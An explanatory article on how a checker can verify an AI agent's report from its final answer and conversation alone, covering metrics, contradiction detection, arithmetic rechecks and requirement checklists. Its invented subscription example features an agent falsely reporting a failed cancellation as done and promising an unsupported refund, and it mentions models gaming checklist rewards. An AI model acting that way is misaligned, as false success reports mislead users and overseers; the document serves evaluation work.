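# Checking an AI Agent's Claims from Its Final Answer and Conversation Alone

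## What a checker can read and what an agent's answer claims

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as web search, a database or a program that runs code, and then writes a report to the user. A checker decides whether to accept that report. The checker may be the user, an employee of the company that runs the agent, or a second language model, which researchers call a judge. Very often the checker reads only the agent's last message and the conversation around it. This answer-only check can catch a wrong sum or a question the agent left unanswered, but even a careful checker cannot catch every error, because the checker never sees the evidence for some claims.

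### What a run leaves behind

An agent works in a loop: it plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which the agent has only partial observations of the true state of the world. The paper gives the example of a command to turn off the lights in a smart home, which works nine times in ten and otherwise fails because of a network delay or system error. An agent that doesn't check the lights afterward may well report success either way.

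An agent's run leaves four kinds of material. The final answer is the last message the agent writes to the user. The conversation is everything the user wrote and the agent's visible replies, but not its tool calls, their results or its private reasoning. The trace is the step-by-step record of the run, including each tool call and what it returned. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents in the trace. The environment state is what the databases, files and accounts the agent worked on contain after the run. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the result is whether a reservation exists in the database.

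The final answer is usually a tiny part of the record of an agent's run. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to track a month's spending and update a savings report. The agent replied "Done—report updated," but the run included 51 recorded events and multiple changes to the environment.

An answer-only check reads only the final answer and the conversation. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes instructions for a judge that does this kind of check, using the user's instruction and the agent's response to spot concealed tool failures. The judge picks one of three classes: the agent admits that a technical problem kept it from answering, it answers but states that the answer is a guess or comes from an alternative source, or it answers confidently and mentions no problem. A concealed failure would fall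 in the third class, along with every answer from a run in which the tools worked.

Names for this kind of check vary. Mohammadi (2026) uses the terms "outcome-only" and "reply-only" judges in *trajectory-judge*. Sanayei and colleagues call a judge that reads only the response "text-based", and use "trace-blind" for any judge without the trace, including some that can inspect the environment state. Anthropic uses "outcome" for the final state of the environment, which Mohammadi's outcome-only judge never sees. "Answer-only" and "answer-local" are plain descriptions, not established terms. Here, an "answer-local" failure is one that a checker can establish from the final answer and the conversation alone.

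### Why people settle for the text

Often a checker has only the conversation and the final answer to work from. A person who asks an assistant to sort out a bill, for example, sees the reply and little else. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without the tool calls. For many of the business products, it was unclear from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

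The gap is sometimes deliberate. A2A, a protocol for handing work from one agent to another, treats the receiving agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the delegating agent gets a card describing the other agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

A company that runs its own agent could store everything, but may prefer not to because tool results can hold bank balances, home addresses or medical appointments. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of shared rules for how software records its own activity, leaves out a tool call's arguments and result unless a developer opts in, and marks both as possibly sensitive. User messages and model outputs are also left out by default, for which OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation, and the need to control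 access to user data separately from access to operational data.

Sanayei and colleagues had five automated judges, all using the same underlying model, grade the same 100 runs. The judge that read only the agent's responses cost $76 for the whole set. The other four, which could inspect the environment state and in two cases the trace, cost between $235 and $2,058.

In a setup that Mohammadi describes as common, a model reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply, then judges whether the agent handled the case well.

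### The subscription example

The following case is invented, although Sanayei and colleagues did include "audit my subscriptions" among their test requests. A user asks an assistant to list every subscription with its price and renewal date, add up the total, and cancel the duplicate music plan. The assistant replies that these are all the user's subscriptions:

| Subscription | Monthly price | Renewal date |
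|---|---|---|
| Music plan | $10.99 | 4 November |
| Music plan (duplicate) | $10.99 | 19 November |
| Video service | $15.49 | 11 November |
| Cloud storage | $2.99 | |
| Newspaper | $20.00 | 1 November |

Below the list, it gives the total as $62.46. It adds that it has cancelled the duplicate music plan, as the user asked, and that a refund will arrive within five days.

Two things went wrong out of the user's sight. The cancellation call returned an error, and the music provider's records still show both plans as active. A sixth subscription sits on a card that the agent never queried. (Agents do usually react to an error this plain, in 91.3% of trials according to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), so the agent in the example is having a bad day.)

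A careful reader who has only the request and the reply can still find two answer-local failures. The five prices add up to $60.46, so the stated total is $2.00 too high. The reply also gives no renewal date for the cloud storage, although the user asked for one.

The refund promise is harder to classify. It is unsupported, because nothing the reader can see gives grounds for it, but it may still be true. Strictly speaking, the five prices are also unsupported, because the lookups behind them are in the trace, which the reader can't see.

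Nothing in the text shows that the cancellation failed. This is a false success, in which the agent reports that it has done the task but the environment state shows that it has not. Nothing in the text reveals the sixth subscription either, so correcting the total to $60.46 would make it match the list but still understate what the user pays each month.

### What would make each statement false

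For a chatbot that only writes text, researchers have sorted errors into two groups, as Lin and colleagues recount. Factuality errors conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors depart from what the user put in. An agent makes other sorts of statement as well. It reports what a tool returned, what it did, and how things now stand in somebody's account, and a checker needs different evidence for each. The statements in the subscription answer sort like this:

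| Statement | What could make it false | Where the evidence sits |
|---|---|---|
| The total is $62.46 | The prices listed above it | The answer's own text |
| The user asked for the cancellation | The user's request | The conversation |
| A refund takes no more than five days | The provider's published refund terms | General facts, outside the run |
| The video service costs $15.49 | The result of the account lookup | A tool's output, in the trace |
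| The agent tried to cancel the duplicate | The list of calls it made | The agent's actions, in the trace |
| The duplicate plan has ended | The provider's records | The environment state |
| These are all the subscriptions | Every account and card the user has | The environment state |

An answer-only checker can verify the total and the wording of the request using just the answer and the conversation. It can also check some general facts. If the agent had written that a plan renews on 31 November, anyone who knows that November has 30 days could reject the date without a log. To check refund terms, the checker would have to know them already or look them up, and looking them up would mean reading more than the answer and the conversation.

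One short sentence can make claims that belong in several rows. "I have cancelled the duplicate music plan" implies that the plan was a duplicate, that the agent made the call, and that the plan has ended. In the example the agent did make the call, so a checker who saw only a list of tool names would find a cancellation and might be satisfied. But the result of the call shows an error, and the provider's records show that the plan is still running. The refund promise also depends on the cancellation, because even if the provider pays refunds within five days, it has no reason to pay one for a plan that nobody has cancelled.

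A tool's output and the environment state need separate rows because they can disagree. Suppose the lookup returned $15.49 from a stored copy of the account page, but the video service had raised its price the week before. The agent would report its evidence correctly but give the wrong price. A checker with the trace would pass the statement, because the error is visible only in the current account.

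The trace also needs careful reading. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. If the agent had opened the music provider's help page before promising the refund, the trace would show the lookup, but whether it supported the promise would depend on what the page contained.

### How to score a checker

A checker reads all or part of a run and either flags it as faulty or lets it pass. Experiments on checkers use a handful of measures, all based on this decision.

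Suppose a checker reviews 100 faulty runs and 100 sound ones, and flags 60 of the faulty runs and 20 of the sound ones. Its recall, the share of faulty runs it flags, is 60/100 = 0.60. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs it flags, is 20/100 = 0.20. Both numbers are needed to judge a checker, because one that flags every run has perfect recall but also a false-alarm rate of 1.00.

Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty. The checker raised 80 flags and 60 were right, so its precision is 60/80 = 0.75. Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This checker's F1 is 0.67.

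Precision depends on how common faults are, and test sets usually contain far more of them than ordinary use does. If the same checker reviews 1,000 runs, of which 5% are faulty, it flags 30 of the 50 faulty runs and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Precision falls to 30/220, about 0.14, so roughly six flags in seven are false alarms, even though the checker's recall and false-alarm rate have not changed. For this reason, Mohammadi, who makes the same conversion to a 5% fault rate, reports recall and false alarms first.

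Some checkers score how suspect a run looks and leave others to choose the cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures such a checker's performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three faulty runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The faulty run scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a faulty run with a sound one, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

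Paired discrimination addresses the problem that a checker may flag some kinds of case more than others, whether or not anything is wrong with them. For example, it might be more likely to flag any reply that mentions a refund. If the faulty runs in a test happen to be refund cases, the checker will flag many of them and appear to have found the faults.

To separate detection from habit, Mohammadi starts from a correct run, plants a single fault in a copy of it, and has the judge assess both versions. Paired discrimination is the flag rate on the faulty versions minus the flag rate on the runs they came from:

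Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their fault-free originals flagged)

Sanayei and colleagues use the same subtraction. Suppose the 100 faulty runs given to the checker with a recall of 0.60 were all refund cases, while the 100 sound runs were a mixture. If the checker also flags 55 of the 100 refund runs as they were before anyone planted a fault, its paired discrimination is 0.60 − 0.55 = +0.05. Subtracting its false-alarm rate on the mixed runs instead would give +0.40. A checker that scores zero does not detect the faults at all, however high its recall, and one that scores below zero flags the untouched runs more often than the faulty ones. The measure needs a fault-free version of every faulty run, which experimenters who plant the faults have but a company looking at its own live traffic normally does not.

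## Contradictions within the answer and with the conversation

A checker could find the wrong total in the subscription answer by reading carefully. A more thorough method is to split the answer into separate claims, put them in a common form, compare the ones that could conflict, and redo the arithmetic in code.

### From sentences to comparable claims

The checker needs to test claims one at a time, and a single sentence can contain several, as the one about the cancelled music plan does. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares answers with retrieved documents, but its splitting step reads only the answer. The system cuts the answer into sentences and asks a language model to break each one into claims that make sense on their own, without unresolved pronouns. The model has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". Saying that a refund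 "may" arrive within five days is a weaker promise than saying it "will", so a checker that drops the "may" could report a conflict that isn't there.

Each claim keeps a link to the sentence it came from, so the checker can show the user where a problem is. Yu and colleagues also tried splitting the whole answer into claims at once. On question-answering tasks, the sentence-by-sentence method had higher recall (0.89 against 0.83) but slightly lower precision.

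Next, the checker puts the claims in a common form. A plan at $10.99 a month and a plan at $131.88 a year cost the same, and "Nov 4" and "4 November" are the same date. "4/11" may also be that date, depending on the country. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) plants conflicting figures in business documents and records which other ways of writing each figure count as equivalent.

The checker then has to choose which claims to compare. By a reasonable count, the subscription answer makes 14 claims: five prices, four renewal dates, the total, and the statements that the list is complete, that the agent cancelled the duplicate, that the user asked for this, and that a refund will arrive within five days. Since n claims form n(n−1)/2 pairs, 14 claims form 91. A research report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, which is a lot of questions to ask a language model.

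Most of those pairs contain unrelated claims, so a checker can group claims by subject and compare only within groups. If the 200 claims fall into 40 groups of five, each group has 10 pairs and the total drops to 400. This misses conflicts between claims in different groups. For example, "No subscription costs more than $15" conflicts with the newspaper's price without mentioning newspapers, so the checker also needs to compare general statements with every group they cover.

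A fact and the statement that contradicts it may be many pages apart, so distance is a poor way to choose which statements to compare. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of long stories written by language models, measures this distance separately for errors of time, quantity and naming. For long documents, Yu and colleagues check each claim against overlapping windows of 25 sentences and then against the whole text. Adding the whole-text check raised recall from 0.66 to 0.72 on one test set but left the overall F1 unchanged on a larger one.

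### Deciding whether two claims conflict

A classifier labels each remaining pair of claims as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The first claim entails the second if the second must be true whenever the first is. The two contradict each other if they cannot both be true, and any other pair is neutral. For example, "The video service costs $15.49" entails that it costs more than $15, contradicts the claim that it costs $13.99, and is neutral toward a claim about its renewal date. Researchers call this task natural language inference, and small models trained for it existed well before today's chatbots. *LegalWiz* (2025) reports that combining such a model with a large language model gave the best balance of precision and recall in tests on synthetic legal documents.

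A loose definition of contradiction produces many false alarms. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) treats two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same object, under the same conditions, at the same time and measured in the same way, and the answer has not withdrawn either of them. The judge must also point to the two passages.

The subscription answer shows why the time condition matters. Its table lists a renewal date of 19 November for the duplicate music plan, but according to the text below, the agent has cancelled that plan. Under the strict definition, this isn't a contradiction, because the table may describe the account as it stood before the cancellation. A hasty checker would report one anyway, since a cancelled plan shouldn't renew.

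### Redoing the arithmetic

Checking each of the 91 pairs does not reveal the wrong total, because $62.46 is compatible with any one of the five prices, such as $20.00 for the newspaper. The total conflicts only with all five prices together, so the checker has to add them up.

Working in cents avoids the small rounding errors that computers make with decimal fractions:

1,099 + 1,099 + 1,549 + 299 + 2,000 = 6,046

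The answer's total is $62.46, which is $2.00 too high. Rounding can't explain the gap, since rounding five prices to the nearest cent changes their sum by at most 2.5 cents. Leaving out the plan the agent had cancelled doesn't explain it either, because the total would then be $49.47.

The sum proves that at least one of the six figures is wrong, but not which one. If the cloud storage really cost $4.99, the total would be right and the error would be in the table. The checker should therefore report the mismatch and leave the correction to someone who can look up the prices.

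Percentages and dates need the same treatment, but the checker also has to decide which convention to use. A price that goes from $12 to $15 has risen by 25%, although the $3 increase is 20% of the new price. The period from 4 November to 19 November is 15 days, or 16 if both dates are counted.

Language models can do sums like these, but there is good reason to leave the final comparison to code. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two automated judges apply ten rules about flawed arguments to the same research reports, and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The rule on calculations had the highest kappa of the ten, at only 0.29. The same judges had a kappa of 0.71 on whether the reports were complete. When they disagreed about a calculation, at least one was wrong, though kappa doesn't show which. A language model is still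 useful for working out which figures a total is supposed to cover.

### How psychologists check papers from their text

Psychologists have used the same approach on published papers, usually because they didn't have the raw data. One method, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), is to check for averages that cannot occur. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean has to be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 is impossible, because a sum of 69 gives 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50.

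The checker also has to know how many questions each person answered. If the 20 people answered three questions each, the mean covers 60 whole numbers, and a sum of 208 gives 3.4667, which rounds to 3.47. If a mean covers 100 or more whole numbers, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test can't detect errors. *The GRIM Test* applied this check to 260 recent articles from leading journals. Only 71 had means the test could check, but 36 of those appeared to have at least one inconsistent mean, and 16 had several. A checker could use the same calculation on an agent that reports an average of 3.47 stars from 20 reviews.

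A second tool, statcheck, recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Papers usually print the p-value next to a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which together determine what the p-value should be. Statcheck converts an article to plain text, extracts results written in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

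Statcheck allows for rounding before it flags anything. For a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom, the recalculated p-value is 0.055, which seems to contradict a printed "p < .05". But the 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and the p-values for that range run from 0.0498 to 0.0613. The printed claim could therefore be true, so statcheck does not flag it.

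Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. Of those articles, 49.6% had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and 12.9% had at least one mismatch that changed whether the result counted as significant. As with the subscription total, the text alone couldn't show which number was wrong, because a misplaced decimal point in the test statistic makes a correct p-value look false.

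The program also read only 67.5% of the results found in a manual check of 49 articles. Many of those it missed were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. It flagged 7.2% of the results it read as errors, against 4.3% in the manual check, partly because it counted "p = .000" as an error and partly because it didn't recognise adjustments for multiple tests. Agents often use tables too, so a checker that reads only running text would miss the results in them.

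### Rules and replies from earlier in the conversation

An internally consistent answer can still break a rule that the user set ten messages earlier. If the user asked at the start for all prices in euros, a table in dollars breaks that rule, and a checker can prove it from the conversation alone.

*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for instructions spread over several messages, puts the check in a formula. Each constraint j has a verifier v_j that returns 1 if the final reply r to conversation x satisfies it and 0 if not. The reply passes only if the product of all k verifiers is 1:

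pass(x, r) = v₁(x, r) × v₂(x, r) × … × v_k(x, r)

A reply therefore fails if it breaks even one rule. If an agent satisfied each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently, it would satisfy all ten only about 60% of the time. A program checks precise rules, such as using a keyword a set number of times, but a looser rule, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide, may need a language model as judge.

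It helps to check separately whether an answer follows instructions and whether it contradicts itself. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) prompts its instruction-following judge to ignore factual errors and internal logical problems unless they break an explicit request. A checker that combines the two questions may reject an answer without identifying what the agent should fix.

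The checker also has to know which rules still apply. Sometimes the user makes this clear, and *SEQUOR* (2026) tests models with messages such as "Forget all constraints provided earlier." *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) covers the often unclear cases, in which a message conflicts with an earlier requirement without any sign that the user meant to change it. If the user asked for euros and later writes "put the total in dollars", the rest of the table might belong in either currency. The checker should report this ambiguity, because it has no grounds for calling the agent wrong.

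A checker can track which rules are in force by listing each one with the message that set it and the message, if any, that ended it. An out-of-date list can cause errors that a checker without a list would avoid. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), the user changes the word that must end every answer from END to DONE. A model given the old list wrote END, and with the updated list it wrote DONE. A checker using the old list would reject the correct answer.

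Asking the agent to keep this list itself may not work. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, on 1,438 replies. The model followed 89% of the active rules in its first reply but only 65% in its eighth, and it applied certain revoked rules in 11% of replies after a change. When told to write down the current rules before answering, it listed them correctly 0.3% of the time and followed them less well. Current frontier models will probably do much better, but a model that can state a rule may still break it. In one case in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, GPT-5.4-mini left out a word count that the user wanted at the end of every response, yet restated the rule correctly when asked about it separately.

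The agent's own earlier replies can also conflict with the final answer. *RankJudge* (2026) has a model write such contradictions without obvious reversals, for example by turning "primary factor" into "one of several factors". In the subscription case, an earlier reply might have called the video service the user's most expensive subscription, while the final table lists a newspaper at a higher price, $20.00. The checker has to compare the prices to see the conflict, because nothing in the table's wording contradicts the earlier reply.

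### When a change is a correction

An agent that finds new information partway through a task should change its answer. If it discovered the newspaper subscription late, it could say that it earlier called the video service the most expensive but has since found a newspaper at $20.00. This withdraws the old claim, so there is no contradiction by the definition in *Beyond Correctness*. If the agent just presents the new table, it has not withdrawn the old claim, and the user may already have acted on it. A checker should flag the unexplained change even when the new figure is correct.

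Changes that the user caused need separate handling. If the user first asked about entertainment subscriptions only and then told the agent to include news, the agent could correctly name a different subscription as the most expensive. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes a filter that separates such user-authorised updates from a model's own inconsistencies. Its diagnostic benchmark has only six specially built conversations, so it gives little idea of how well the filter would work on ordinary ones.

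### How well checkers find contradictions

Tests of contradiction detection predate tool-using agents. The 2021 benchmark DECODE tests whether a model can tell if the last utterance in a dialogue contradicts earlier ones. CDConv, a similar Chinese benchmark from 2022, distinguishes contradictions within a sentence, contradictions of the dialogue's history, and confusions of role. Mündler and colleagues later studied self-contradiction in text generated by instruction-tuned language models and proposed prompts to detect and reduce it.

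For longer texts, the benchmark ContraDoc has 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 without any, averaging about 38 sentences. Most of its eight error types, such as clashing numbers or relationships, are plain self-contradictions, but one covers conflicts with facts about the world, which a comparison of sentences might not reveal. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, reran it with two older models. The last column gives the share of all faulty documents in which the model also quoted the inconsistent sentence:

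| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Quoted the right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, majority of several verdicts | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, reviewing its first verdict | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA3.2-90B, asked once | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA3.2-90B, reviewing its first verdict | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

With these false-alarm rates, most flags would be wrong in ordinary use. If 5% of answers contained a contradiction, about one in eleven of GPT-4o's flags would be right when it was asked once. Letting it review its verdict would raise this to about one in five, but it would miss more real contradictions. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people also struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting sentences are far apart, so human readers aren't a safe benchmark.

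A model that finds one contradiction in a document may still miss others. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of faulty documents to make 224 longer ones with two inconsistent sentences each. GPT-4o, using the majority method, flagged 88% of these but quoted both sentences in fewer than 5%. To find more, they delete the quoted sentences and ask again until the model finds nothing more. On the original documents, this raised the share of correctly quoted sentences from 0.54 to 0.63, but it also raised the number of sentences quoted per document from two to more than six. A final filtering step brought the number back to about two and the share down to 0.57.

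Newer models do better on dialogues. *VISTA* (2025) uses conversations in which one model-written turn contradicts an earlier one. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 89.1 out of 100 when it judged the conversation directly, and 86.1 when it checked separate claims alongside the conversation. Without the full conversation, the claim-based method scored 61.2 points lower. In the paper's example, an assistant says that its brother lives out of town and later that its brother lives in the city. In isolation, these claims could describe two brothers, but in the conversation there is clearly only one.

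Splitting an answer into claims can still help despite that risk. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on answers that contradicted retrieved documents. It reached an F1 of 49.6% with their claim-based method, which checks each claim against the full documents before giving a verdict, compared with 33.2% with a single direct question. Together, the two results favour splitting the answer but checking each claim alongside the surrounding text.

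Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, give a checker far more text to compare. *ReportLogic* (2026) names inconsistency between sections as one failing of reports that often lost comparisons with other reports. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine research systems on 100 tasks. GPT-5.2 looked for factual and logical contradictions within each report, and the researchers converted the number it found into a score out of 100. The systems' average scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4. Because nobody planted contradictions in these reports, the scores don't show how many GPT-5.2 missed.

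A high consistency score didn't mean that a report was well supported. Grok-4.1-Thinking DeepSearch scored 89.2 for consistency but only 17.7 on whether its cited sources backed its statements. The system that scored highest on source support, at 68.6, had the second-lowest consistency score, 80.2. Detailed, well-sourced reports may contain more statements that can conflict, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

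### A total that adds up from a wrong price

None of the checks described so far would catch the error in a slightly changed version of the subscription example. Suppose the account lookup returned $18.49 for the video service, but the agent misread it as $15.49, then added the five listed prices correctly and gave the total as $60.46. No two claims conflict, the sum is correct, and the answer follows all the user's rules. If the agent had given the same misread price in an earlier reply, the two would agree, and a careless checker might take that as confirmation. The user actually pays $63.46 a month, but the evidence for this is in the tool's output, which the checker can't see.

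An answer can also be free of contradictions when its sources disagree. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks, in which an agent reviews a company's files and reports warning signs. Each conflict changed a recurring figure in some folders and left it alone in others. A good report points out the discrepancy and the need to reconcile the figures. An agent that picks one figure and uses it throughout will produce a report with no contradiction in it, so the evaluator grades each report against a separate list of the planted conflicts.

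## Missing parts of the answer

The subscription answer gives a wrong total and also leaves out the renewal date in the cloud storage row. A checker finds omissions like this by listing what the user asked for, which is the harder step, and then comparing the list with what the agent delivered.

### Turning the request into a list

The checker first splits the request into separate requirements. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses such lists to train models and gives criteria for writing them. Each entry is a yes/no question about the response, and a response is acceptable only if every answer is yes. The list should cover most of what matters, include only what follows from the request, and put one requirement in each question. "Does the table give all prices and renewal dates?" breaks the last rule because it combines two requirements, and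 the subscription answer meets only the one about prices.

A language model can write the list from the request alone. In a prompt from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the model first identifies the type of task, the expected form of the answer and any stated constraints. It then outlines what a strong answer would cover and how an answer would most likely fail, and writes four to seven questions that a judge can answer separately.

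Later messages from the user can change the list. "Also tell me which ones I can pause" adds an entry, and "leave out the newspaper, my employer pays for it" removes the newspaper's price and renewal date. The checker can track these changes the same way as the rules in the previous section.

It's best to write the list of requirements before reading the answer. A checker who first sees an answer with five tidy rows may assume the task asked for only those five. To avoid this kind of bias in their benchmark of checklists, *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write the requirements without seeing any of the responses.

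Seeing other answers to the same request may help, though. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* compares checklists made by direct prompting with checklists made by having models write responses of varying quality, then prompting for all the ways those responses could fail. In a manual review of 50 requests, the response-based checklists scored 90 against 68 for keeping to one requirement per question, and 82 against 74 for covering what matters. GPT-4o, reviewing 500 requests, rated them slightly lower on coverage, at 65 against 69.

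### Marking and scoring the answer

The checker then marks each requirement as answered, partly answered, declined with a reason, or ignored. To get a single score, it gives each requirement i a weight wᵢ for its importance and a credit cᵢ between 0 and 1, and takes the weighted average:

coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For the subscription request, with invented weights, the marks could look like this:

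| Requirement | Weight | Mark | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of subscriptions | 80 | Answered | 1 |
| A price for each | 60 | Answered | 1 |
| A renewal date for each | 40 | Partly answered (4 of 5) | 0.8 |
| The total | 60 | Answered | 1 |
| The duplicate plan's cancellation | 100 | Answered | 1 |

Coverage is (80 + 60 + 32 + 60 + 100) / 340 = 332/340, or about 0.98. The score is very high even though the total is wrong and the cancellation failed, because coverage only measures whether the reply addresses each part, and the reply gives a total and reports a cancellation. Under the stricter rule that every answer must be yes, the reply fails because the date is missing. A checker should therefore name the missing item, which the user can act on, and treat the score as extra information.

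Automated judges agree less with people when they can mark a requirement "partly answered". *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compares the two on criteria for long research reports, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible mark. The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with two marks, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when a third mark for partial credit was added. Some of this drop is expected because three marks leave more room for disagreement, but it is still a good reason to split a requirement into pieces that are each either present or missing. The subscription request would then have 13 pieces: the list, five prices, five renewal dates, the total and the cancellation. The answer has 12 of them, and a short program could find the empty cell.

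The checker also has to decide how much credit to give a requirement marked "declined with a reason". For example, the agent might have written that the storage provider doesn't show a renewal date. If the checker gives this no credit, an agent does no worse by leaving the cell blank without explanation. If it gives full credit, an agent could get a perfect score by declining everything with a reason. Taking declined items out of the calculation has the same problem, because an agent that supplied only the list and declined the rest would score 1.00. The simplest solution is to report the share of declined requirements next to the coverage score. The reason may also be false, and the checker usually can't tell.

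The weights can decide which of two answers wins. Suppose one answer gives all the renewal dates but omits the cancellation, and another reports the cancellation but gives no dates. If these are the only two requirements, with weights of 70 for the dates and 30 for the cancellation, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a reversal of the same size. It also reports that when a list has no rule for trading one criterion against another, some judges make one up, such as choosing the answer that meets more criteria. A company that ranks agents by coverage should set the weights itself and publish them with the scores.

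An answer with little content can also score high. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports that in early training runs, models rewarded for completing checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The paper addressed this by adding a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material and in a suitable tone.

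### How well judges agree with people

Judges have worked from written criteria for several years. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), in 2023 G-Eval gave a language model criteria and evaluation steps for each task, and in 2025 HealthBench had a model grade medical conversations against criteria from physicians. More recent methods write a new list of criteria for each request. In *RubricRAG* (2026), judges told good responses from bad ones better with lists that people wrote for the specific request than with coarser criteria or none.

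A specific question helps most when the requirement appears earlier in the conversation. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MultiChallenge* with 273 conversations averaging five turns. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A person wrote one yes/no question for each conversation, in this case whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Judges given these questions agreed with human raters about 94% of the time, compared with 37% when they had the full conversation and general pass criteria instead.

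The 37% agreement is worse than it looks, because the human raters passed only about 23% of the replies, and a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judges must have passed at least half of the replies that the raters failed. They were 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do better without help. But the person who wrote the question had already done the hard part by connecting the allergy to the dessert.

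*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, tested six newer judges on 1,712 marks. Their kappa with human graders ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. Their macro F1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, well above the 0.72 to 0.76 for research reports, perhaps because it is more debatable whether a long report meets a criterion. In both cases, the judges worked from a list of criteria that somebody else had written.

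### Unstated requirements and faulty lists

Users leave out much of what they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for a walking tour for the elderly, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes. The unstated requirement in the subscription request is less clear. "The total" might mean the cost of everything on the list ($60.46) or what the user will pay each month once the duplicate is gone ($49.47). A checker that assumes one meaning will fail a good answer that used the other, so it should accept either as long as the answer makes clear which one it used.

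*RubricBench* measures how much a poor list of criteria lowers a judge's accuracy. The judge has to pick the better response in each of 1,147 pairs, many chosen because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own lists were right about 58% of the time at best (guessing would give 50%). With lists from human experts, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues kept the models and prompts the same in both conditions, so the gap comes from the lists.

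*RubricRAG* found that models generating a list of criteria without examples tend to write generic and under-specified ones. The subscription answer would satisfy "Is the answer clear and well organised?" even though the date is missing. Showing the model human-written lists for similar requests made its lists more like those people wrote, though they still fell short. A generated list can also include things the user never asked for. If a model adds "Does the answer suggest cheaper alternatives?", a complete answer will appear to have a gap.

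Asking several judges doesn't solve this if they all use the same list. Five judges might all say that an answer is complete because their list has no question about renewal dates. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a way to clarify criteria without human labels. The method increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

### Omissions that leave no gap in the answer

Even a perfect list of requirements wouldn't reveal the sixth subscription. The user asked for every subscription, so one requirement might be "Does the answer list every subscription?" It looks like any other requirement, but a judge can't check it from the answer. A judge that sees five neat rows will probably mark it as met, and so accept the agent's claim that it listed every subscription.

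An answer can therefore be incomplete in two ways. It can leave out something the user asked for, which a careful reader can see. It can also leave out something that the tools returned or would have returned. The missing renewal date could be both. If the account page showed the date, the agent left out a fact it had, but the reader knows only that the cell is empty.

Who can find an omission depends on where the agent lost the information. If a lookup returned six subscriptions and the agent copied only five, a checker could find the missing one by comparing the trace with the answer. In the example, the agent never queried the second card. The trace would show which accounts the agent searched, but a checker would also have to know that the second card exists.

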